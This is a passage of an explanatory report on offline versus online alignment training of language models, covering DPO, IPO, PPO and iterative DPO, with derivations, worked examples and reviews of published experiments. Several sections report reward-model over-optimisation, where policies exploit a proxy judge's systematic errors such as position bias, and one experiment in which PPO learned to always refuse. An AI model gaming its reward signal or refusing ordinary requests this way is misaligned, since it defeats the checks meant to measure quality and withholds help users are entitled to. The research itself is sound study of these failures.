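# Offline and Online Alignment of Language Models: What Each Experimental Setting Shows

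## What do "offline" and "online" mean when a language model is aligned?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then on judgments of responses, to make the answers people prefer more likely and the others less likely. When engineers speak of aligning a language model, they usually mean this last step. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

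In offline alignment, all the responses and judgments exist before training begins, and the model learns from that fixed set. In online alignment, the model writes new responses during training, a judge evaluates them, and the model learns from those judgments. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, where an online learner acts in its environment and an offline learner studies a record of past actions. For a language model in alignment training, the judge is almost all of the environment, and much of the confusion about the terms arises because papers differ on what the judge is and where its judgments come from.

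### Preference pairs, rewards and the objective

The starting point is a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and follows instructions passably. For a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This makes the model a policy, π(y | x), which in reinforcement learning is a rule that maps a situation to a distribution over actions. Developers freeze one copy of the model as the reference model, π_ref, and train another.

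Judgments are usually collected as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. This is because human raters often struggle to give accurate absolute marks and find it easier to say which of two responses they like better, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and plan a trip to the French countryside. Suppose the labeller prefers the Notre-Dame response.

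To turn such choices into something a computer can maximise, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

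Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The derivation below depends on this fact. The formula is an idealisation because it puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

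A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers commonly start from the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model on the preference pairs. They minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. This loss is small when the model scores the preferred response clearly higher.

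The policy then has to earn a high reward without wandering too far from where it began:

maximise E_π( r(x, y) ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π( log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

E_π stands for the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The second line defines the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree everywhere and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would seldom give. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only around the kind of responses it learned from, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In practice, the policy can still move far from the reference model. In an early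 Anthropic run that Dong and colleagues cite, the ratio π/π_ref was more than e²⁵ on average, or some 72 billion.

### The DPO loss in three steps

The original form of RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximise an objective based on that model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

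Step one finds the best possible policy for a given reward. Divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is π_opt. Compared with the reference model, π_opt favours responses with higher rewards, and does so more strongly when β is small. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 1, π_opt makes that one about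 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

This does not yet help anyone to train a model, since nobody can sum over all possible responses to get Z(x). Step two turns the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The optimal policy for any reward therefore determines that reward, up to a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

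In step three this expression replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula contains only a difference of rewards, the term β log Z(x) appears in both, and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt, and asking that the observed choices be as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss:

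L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that, at β = 0.1, training makes the Notre-Dame answer e⁴ times more likely and the countryside answer e⁶ times less likely. The bracket is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1 and the loss is about 0.31. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The update's weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves, falling from 0.5 to about 0.27 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

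DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the optimisation is perfect, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem establishes how much a given fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward before that point. The DPO loss also accepts any pair of responses, regardless of who wrote them or when. The RLHF objective averages over the policy's own samples, but the DPO loss does not require them, so it can be used offline as well as online.

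PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) still sample responses from the policy during training. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each response, and the algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. Both algorithms clip the update, so that changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its value at sampling time brings no further gain. PPO estimates the expected score with an additional network, which takes up memory. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts at a mathematics problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the correct ones count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5. If all four are correct, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Many versions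 also divide the differences by the spread of the scores. Both algorithms are usually used with a penalty on KL divergence.

### One prompt in an offline run and in an online run

The offline run below follows the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give for DPO, with the Paris question as one prompt among thousands.

1. Before training, the starting model writes two responses to the Paris prompt. People compare them and mark Notre-Dame as the better answer. No model changes.
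2. The developers store this pair with all the others and close the dataset.
3. Training begins. For the Paris pair, the software computes how probable each stored response is under the policy and under the reference model, four numbers in all, and enters them in the DPO loss. The loss updates the policy. The policy writes nothing at this step, and nobody judges anything.
4. If the run passes through the dataset again, the same two responses come back with the same label, even if the policy would by now answer the question quite differently.

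Developers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from other models rather than the starting model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference model, so that it is closer to the data.

For the online run, the procedure of Guo and colleagues serves well because it uses the same loss. (Paris is their illustration; their experiments were on summarising posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue.)

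1. The developers take the prompts from a preference dataset and leave the stored responses and labels aside.
2. The current policy, in their case a small version of Google's PaLM 2, writes two responses to the Paris prompt.
3. A larger version of PaLM 2 judges them. It receives a written instruction about what makes a good response, sees the pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a position, and the software averages the two verdicts.
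4. The DPO loss updates the policy. The calculation treats the two responses as given text and does not try to trace how a change in the policy would have changed them.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next step. By the time the Paris prompt returns, both answers may recommend Notre-Dame, and the labeller has to choose on finer points.

Many online runs replace the labeller with a reward model, which developers first fit to the same stored preference pairs an offline run would use. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built their comparison this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, so both arms rest on the same human judgments. Both arms also use the same prompts and minimise the same loss (IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared error in place of the logistic curve). The responses come from the dataset in the offline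 arm and from the current policy in the online arm.

### Three questions behind two words

The terms "offline" and "online" tend to combine three distinctions about a training run: whether the current policy wrote the responses, whether the responses were generated during training, and whether the judgments are new. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) say they shorten "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline" because the literature does. A survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, keeps the pairs of terms separate. It uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" for whose responses the model learns from, and "online" and "offline" for whether training keeps gathering new interactions or works from a fixed dataset.

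If the starting model wrote every response in an offline dataset, those responses are on-policy at the first training step. After one update they are, strictly speaking, off-policy, because the policy has changed and the dataset has not, a point Guo and colleagues make about DPO. An online run can also be somewhat off-policy. Most people would call a run online if it generates responses throughout training, even if it uses a copy of the model that is refreshed only every so many steps, or mixes new responses with old ones. The name of the algorithm doesn't determine whether a run is online or offline. Researchers have run DPO online, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments with an offline PPO, in which the data never change.

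Iterative DPO falls between offline and online alignment. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes how developers first fit a preference model to offline pairs. The current policy then writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the preference model picks the pair with the clearest winner and loser, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on these pairs. Generation and training repeat for a few rounds, typically with different prompts each time. On this description, PPO is the same idea with a round at every step.

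The terms "offline" and "online" are least clear about whether the preference judgments are new. A frozen reward model can give a new response a new score, but it extrapolates that score from old human choices, whereas fresh human labels record new ones. In its full loop, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) has the current policy write two answers to a new prompt, obtains a preference between them, adds the pair to a growing dataset, and refits the reward model to all of it before improving the policy. Dong and colleagues describe "online iterative" RLHF similarly, with developers deploying intermediate models and asking people for feedback on what those models write, and they name Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. But they use the same term for their own recipe, in which a preference model fitted beforehand supplies the labels.

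| Method | Does the current policy write the responses? | Does anyone generate them during training? | Are the judgments new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No, or at most for the very first step | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | At the start of each round, then less and less until the next | Yes, in rounds | New labels, usually from a preference model fitted beforehand |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Yes, or a version a few updates old | Yes, continually | New scores that rest on old human judgments |
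| Training with fresh human labels | Usually the latest version, in rounds | Yes | Yes, people judge the new responses |

Guo and colleagues' own table classifies iterative DPO as having online feedback. Their caption cautions that a reward model trained on stored pairs has never had feedback on the policy's responses, so the mismatch between old data and new output affects the reward model instead of the policy. In theoretical work, the two settings can also differ in their objective. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) defines the offline setting by a fixed set of pairs from the reference policy and the online setting by a dataset that grows during training, much as this report does. But in line with earlier results for each setting, its offline objective is the expected reward alone, while its online objective includes a regularising penalty. The guarantees for the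 two settings therefore concern different objectives, and their bounds cannot be compared directly.

Most experiments called "online" collect no new human judgments. They belong in the second or third row of the table, or use another language model as the judge. The main reason is cost. Dong and colleagues call human feedback extremely expensive and instead train a proxy preference model on open datasets. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, score responses to open-ended requests with a published reward model, and mathematics with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. Other experiments simulate the human labellers from the start. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the preference labels come from a "gold" reward model much larger than the reward models used in training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*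 (2026) trains Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, using written comments from an "expert" that is itself a model, the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

The choice of judge affects what a comparison of offline and online training can show. In the experiment of Tang and colleagues, the online judge learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so the online arm has no additional information about what people want. Zhang and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show formally that passing data through a learned model cannot add information. Any online advantage must then come from how training uses the information, and that needs explaining. In the experiment of Guo and colleagues, the offline arm learns from stored human preferences, while the online arm learns from a larger language model's judgments of fresh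 responses. A difference between the arms could therefore come from the source of the judgments, the freshness of the responses, or both. A mathematics checker, by contrast, can judge any answer the policy produces, however far training has changed the policy, as long as the correct result is on file.

### Adaptability and universality

Papers on alignment methods often make, or suggest, two broader claims, and offline and online experiments bear on them differently.

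A method is *adaptable* if it keeps working as the model's own output changes. Training alters what the policy writes, so a method that improves the policy at first may later be learning from responses the policy would no longer give, or from a judge that wasn't trained on the kind it now gives. The typical failure is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. To test adaptability, an experimenter has to let the policy change substantially and track its quality, either over successive rounds or against the KL divergence from the reference model. The evaluator that measures quality should also be different from the labeller that trained the policy. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2 for the labels, and Google's Gemini Pro and human raters to assess the finished models. More loosely, "adaptable" can mean easy to retrain for a new purpose, as when Liu and colleagues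 hope that flexible use of data will make models "more adaptable to new tasks and user populations".

A method is *universal* if it works across models, data, judges and tasks. No experiment covers all of that, so any such claim has to be judged by what the experimenters varied and what they held fixed. Guo and colleagues speak of the "generality" of their procedure because it improved results with three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. For IPO and SLiC, human raters compared the online and offline versions on summarisation, and a single family of models provided both the policy and the labeller. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the task and the type of judge, but every run began from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or from a version of it they had already trained with online DPO. A method could pass either test and fail the other. It could also do well on many datasets in short offline runs that hardly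 change the policy, which would be some evidence of universality but almost none of adaptability.

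## Which setting gives the better model from the same preference data?

In most published comparisons, online training gives the better model, even when its labeller is trained only on the preference pairs used for offline training. The size of the advantage varies considerably, and offline training can give the better model, depending on the quality of the labels and how well the experimenters tuned each algorithm.

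### One loss, two sources of responses

The most careful early test, by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, dates from 2024. They needed to evaluate many partly trained policies by the same standard that had produced the training labels, and human raters were too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had faced the same problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Tang and colleagues adapted this method.

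1. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on an existing dataset of human comparisons.
2. The golden model relabelled every pair in that dataset. From this point its preferences count as the truth, and the human labels play no further part.
3. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. In the online arm, a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, first learned from the relabelled pairs and then judged the policy's new responses.
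5. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was a policy that had trained online with the golden model itself as labeller, so it had information that neither arm could get.

The experiment used four datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Every policy of a given size started from the same model. That model had been fine-tuned on both the winning and the losing responses in all four datasets, so it could already write the kind of text that the pairs contain.

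Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) derived IPO (identity preference optimisation), the loss in both arms, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to cure a weakness of DPO. Suppose that one of two answers wins every recorded comparison. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a certain win only as an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss goes on falling until the loser's probability is zero, however strong the penalty on KL divergence is meant to be. A dataset with one label per pair looks just like this, even if only 80% of raters would really have chosen the winner. IPO starts from a different objective, the probability that the policy's response beats one from whatever source wrote the dataset, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force. The loss is:

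L_IPO = average of ( log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

The first two terms measure how far training has moved the policy towards the winner and away from the loser. DPO always rewards a larger gap between winner and loser, whereas IPO sets a target gap of 1/(2τ) and penalises gaps above or below it. At τ = 0.1, the default in the experiment, the target is 5, so the odds of the winner against the loser should grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At τ = 1 the factor is only about 1.6. In the worked example for DPO, training opened a gap of 4 + 6 = 10 between the two Paris answers. That overshoots the IPO target at τ = 0.1 by 5, so the IPO loss is 25, the same as before training.

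*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same formula. Tang and colleagues call the constant β and print the target as β/2 in their main text. With that target, a larger β would push the policy further from the reference model, which contradicts their description of β as the strength of regularisation. Their appendix matches the version above.

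### KL divergence as a budget

Two training runs are hard to compare step by step. A higher learning rate changes the policy more in the same number of steps, and an online step takes more computation because the policy has to write the responses. Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, treating the divergence as a budget. Any change to the policy uses some of it, and a good method achieves higher quality for the same amount. To measure the divergence, they had the policy answer 256 prompts and added up, token by token, how far its probabilities for the next token differed from those of the starting model.

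In both arms the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Gao and colleagues had found the same shape with PPO, and fitted a formula to it:

R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in the gold reward, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The derivative of R is zero at log d = α/β − 1, where the gain peaks. The gain returns to zero at log d = α/β, where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The peak gain is higher with a larger proxy or one trained on more comparisons.

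The rise occurs because a proxy that has learned anything can distinguish a plainly bad response from a decent one. The fall points to systematic errors in the proxy, which the policy learns to exploit. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the proxy's score were the true reward plus random noise, selecting for a high score would still raise the true reward, just by less than the score suggests. Tang and colleagues found one systematic error in their preference model, which tended to favour a position in the pair. Online training exploited this easily until they had the model judge every pair in both orders. The proxy also grew less accurate as the online policy's responses moved away from those the proxy was trained on. The offline arm has no proxy, but a policy can similarly keep improving its fit to the finite set of stored pairs after its own responses have started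 to get worse. IPO's built-in target did not prevent the fall in either arm.

At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. This lead was large on summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller on the Chatbot Arena votes and harmlessness.

The tuning mostly favoured the offline arm. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs over several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, so they could pick the best offline result at each divergence, while the online arm used a single configuration. But that configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task. This may partly explain the online arm's large lead on that task, and it makes the ranking of the four tasks by size of lead less trustworthy than the overall finding that online training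 does better.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They compare PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Even with n = 1,000, best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of only about 6 nats, and PPO needs far more to achieve a similar improvement. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL divergence with no gain. Tang and colleagues use the same loss in both arms, which removes part of this problem, but fresh and stored responses may still change a policy in different ways. Each arm's peak performance is therefore better evidence. Both arms could diverge as far as their settings allowed, and the online arm still reached the higher peak.

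Some doubts remain about whether the result generalizes. The golden model and its proxies are all T5 networks, so the proxies may have predicted the golden model's preferences more easily than they would have predicted people's. That would favor the online arm, since only it benefits from a good proxy. The evaluation prompts came from the training data. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were well behind the best of 2024, although the gap between online and offline training persisted when they enlarged the policy to 11 billion parameters.

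### DPO, iterative DPO and PPO

A developer in 2024 was more likely to ask whether to use DPO or PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, PPO and iterative DPO. At the time, DPO often scored best on academic benchmarks, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO.

SafeRLHF is a dataset of over 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the labels into a single preference for the more helpful answer if both were safe, and for the safer one otherwise. They then trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and with PPO. When training started from a version already fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses, the DPO model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time and the PPO model 99.6%. The PPO model was also far more helpful, scoring 4.47 against −1.62 on a scale where Beaver, the model that the dataset's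 creators released, scores zero. When training started from a model that had not been trained on the dataset, DPO's safety rate dropped to 55.4% while PPO's stayed at 99.5%.

Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate to 95.8% by removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, but its helpfulness fell to −2.86. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9%, with helpfulness at −2.96. The table below gives their main results. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the figure is the average score from a reward model not used in training. The last two columns show results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on competitive programming problems.

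| | SafeRLHF, safe answers | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, reward | APPS, introductory problems solved | CodeContests, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.532 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.611 | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 0.718 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

In the SafeRLHF columns, DPO's figures come from the filtered data and PPO's from the full set, so the two methods are not compared on the same pairs. An appendix reports PPO with the same filtering, and the order changes. PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, slightly below DPO's, and its helpfulness dropped sharply to −8.04. Every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer, so the reward model learned only about safety, and the policy learned to always refuse. The two runs seem to have started from different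 fine-tuned models, so the exact margin means little. Still, an online method optimizes for whatever its reward model has learned, and here that did more damage than training with DPO on the fixed dataset.

On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 test questions. It judged PPO's answer better than DPO's on 42 questions and worse on 30, with 28 ties. PPO also beat iterative DPO by 36 to 28. These results are weak evidence that PPO is better, because 72 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 42 to 30 about one time in five. Human raters favoured PPO over DPO by 45 to 29, but they agreed with GPT-4's individual verdicts only 60% of the time.

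The most striking results were on code. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, public tests narrow them to ten, and the problem counts as solved if one of the ten passes hidden tests. After one pass of DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%. Iterative DPO did worse than no alignment, even though its labels were nearly perfect because they came from running the programs. PPO's success also depended on model size. On APPS, another programming benchmark, it did not improve the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama (29.4% of introductory problems solved, against 30.0% before alignment) and modestly improved the 13-billion-parameter version.

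### How tuning reversed a result

PPO's results in the table depend on three adjustments. Plain PPO, with 64 responses in each batch, reduced the share of introductory APPS problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then added the adjustments one at a time.

The first change, normalising the advantages, brought the result back to 38.1%. An advantage is the difference between a response's score and the score PPO expected, and normalising rescales these differences within a batch so that a few extreme ones can't dominate the update. A much larger batch then raised the result to 42.3%. The last change raised it to 44.4% by letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a running average of its past versions, so that the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to its starting point. On the hardest problems, the same three changes raised PPO's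 result from 1.1% to 9.1%, compared with 3.9% before alignment.

Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the introductory problems, nearly twice as high as plain PPO but clearly below PPO with all three changes, so the winner depended on how PPO was tuned. On HH-RLHF, the three changes together added only 0.012 to plain PPO's score of 0.706, which was already well above both forms of DPO. Tuning may have mattered more for the programming problems because a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, so a small batch could contain very few successes to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues note that PPO and GRPO rely on noisy estimates of the reward, while DPO calculates its loss from a pair without that noise.

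Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and a few values of β for DPO, a much smaller search than the one that fixed PPO's poor performance. Their results show that a well-tuned PPO can beat an ordinary DPO, but not how DPO would have performed with equal tuning.

### What each design isolates

The two arms in Tang and colleagues' comparison differ only in the online procedure, so the gap must come from the fresh responses together with the proxy that labels them. In further experiments, they try to find out which part of the procedure matters. Xu and colleagues changed much more at once when they went from DPO to PPO. They replaced the loss, added a reward model and a network that estimates expected scores, and switched from stored responses to new ones. On the code problems, the available information also changed, because PPO could run every program it generated against the tests, while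 DPO on CodeContests had only the stored programs.

Iterative DPO helps separate these effects because it keeps DPO's loss but changes where the responses come from. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO's reward was 0.067 higher than DPO's, and PPO's was another 0.040 higher. If equal differences in reward mean roughly equal differences in quality, more than half of PPO's lead over DPO comes from training on the model's own newly judged responses. Liu and colleagues cite an offline version of PPO that performs about as well as offline DPO, which also supports this. On code, though, new responses improved DPO very little, so PPO's lead over iterative DPO is nearly as large as its lead over offline DPO. Part of PPO's lead over iterative DPO may reflect how often each method generates new responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues vary when they compare online DPO with GRPO.

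### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly agree that online training gives the better model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulated-judge design with other models. They relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs with a gold reward model built on Mistral 7B, then trained Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters using either offline DPO or three rounds of iterative DPO. The proxy reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, so the online arm did not benefit from a stronger network. With the larger policy, the offline model beat its starting model in 78.6% of comparisons, and the iterative model did so in 84.3%. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, their win rates were 47.9% and 61.1%. Each round used a third of the prompts, and the iterative model overtook the offline one only in the last round. It also took 2.67 hours to train instead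 of 0.92, so the comparison holds data equal but not computation.

Zhang and colleagues then flipped some of the preference labels. With 30% flipped, the two methods had similar win rates against the starting model, at 67.2% for iterative DPO and 66.0% for offline DPO. With 45% flipped, the labels were only slightly better than random. Offline DPO stayed close to the starting model, at 52.1%, but iterative DPO fell to 16.8%, far worse than not training at all. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to iterative DPO's dependence on win-or-lose labels from a proxy trained on the noisy data.

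Liu and colleagues report a larger lead on a somewhat newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. On instruction-following, the online versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO (a loss that uses single responses marked good or bad) beat a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions did. The online and offline versions were trained on responses from different sources, not tied to one original set of pairs, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the same preference data can yield. They also closed the gap by using a modified loss on suitable offline data.

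Developers have also moved toward online training in practice. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small open-weight models, describes online DPO as the final stage of training for its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning. The reward model scores only the final answer, with the reasoning removed. The developers use this stage to improve conversation and instruction-following, but we can't tell from this choice alone how an offline version would have done.

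*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, found the opposite order. Its online arm adapted the method of Guo and colleagues, with 16 responses per prompt, and both arms used scores from the same external reward model. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes the difference to the online policy repeatedly exploiting the reward model's biases, whereas the offline run used the reward model only once, to label the dataset. That is plausible with an external reward model. But a policy that exploits its reward model would usually improve for a while before declining, as in the curves of Tang and colleagues, and this one never clearly improved. Poor tuning of the online run could also explain the flat line, given how far plain PPO fell on APPS before it was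 tuned.

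## What does a fixed dataset leave undecided?

A preference dataset contains comparisons of only a tiny share of the responses a model could give. Training on it still changes the probabilities of the others, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one. When training makes a stored response less likely, some other response has to become more likely, and the dataset may have no comparisons involving that response. A dataset's *coverage* is how well its responses represent those a policy might give, and much of the theory uses coverage to explain the advantage of online training.

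### Three responses and one comparison

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has only three possible responses. In a slightly altered version of their example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset holds one pair, in which the labeller preferred A to B. The reference probabilities of A and B are equal, so they cancel in the DPO loss:

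L_DPO = log( 1 + ( π(B) / π(A) )^β )

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the policy sometimes gives A and never gives B. (A real network can only approach a probability of zero.) C does not appear in the formula, so the two policies below have the same loss.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
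| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.62 nats |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.83 nats |

Nine times out of ten, Policy 2 gives a response that nobody has judged. The β in the DPO loss is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it multiplies only the log-ratios of stored responses, so the two policies have the same loss at every value of β. Less certain labels don't solve this either. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B, but that doesn't determine the probability of C.

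A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples does distinguish policy 1 from policy 2. Nine in ten samples from policy 2 are C, for which log(π/π_ref) is log 9, or 2.20. The rest are A, with a log-ratio of log(0.10/0.45), or −1.50. The average is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 1.50 = 1.83. Samples from policy 1 are mostly A, with a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.69, and the log-ratio for C is 0, so the average is 0.62. Adding any positive multiple of this average to the DPO loss therefore favours policy 1. The penalty favours (0.82, 0, 0.18) slightly more, because that policy keeps A and C in the same proportion as the reference model does.

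The penalty does not depend on whether C is a good response. If people would prefer C to A, policy 2 is better, and the penalty steers training away from it. RLHF adds a reward model's estimate of how good C is, which can also be wrong. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if the reward model scores C higher than A by β log 40.5, C becomes nine times as likely as A, as in policy 2. At β = 0.1 that difference is only 0.37, so a small error is enough to produce policy 2 despite the penalty.

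In the original example, the reference model never gives C. The optimal RLHF policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, so it can never give C either, but a policy that minimises the DPO loss can. Xu and colleagues used this case to prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that does. They then trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, using data that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept them unlikely and found the best policy.

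### Global and local coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues turn this contrast into a theorem. They suppose that the reference model wrote the stored responses, and they define two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y.

Local coverage requires the same only near the reference model:

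π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_ε for every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

In the altered example, C_glo is 10, which is the ratio for a policy that always answers C. A single pair misses C 81% of the time, but twenty pairs all miss it only about 1.5% of the time. C_glo is far larger for language models. If the reference model gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and C_glo is at least 10³⁰.

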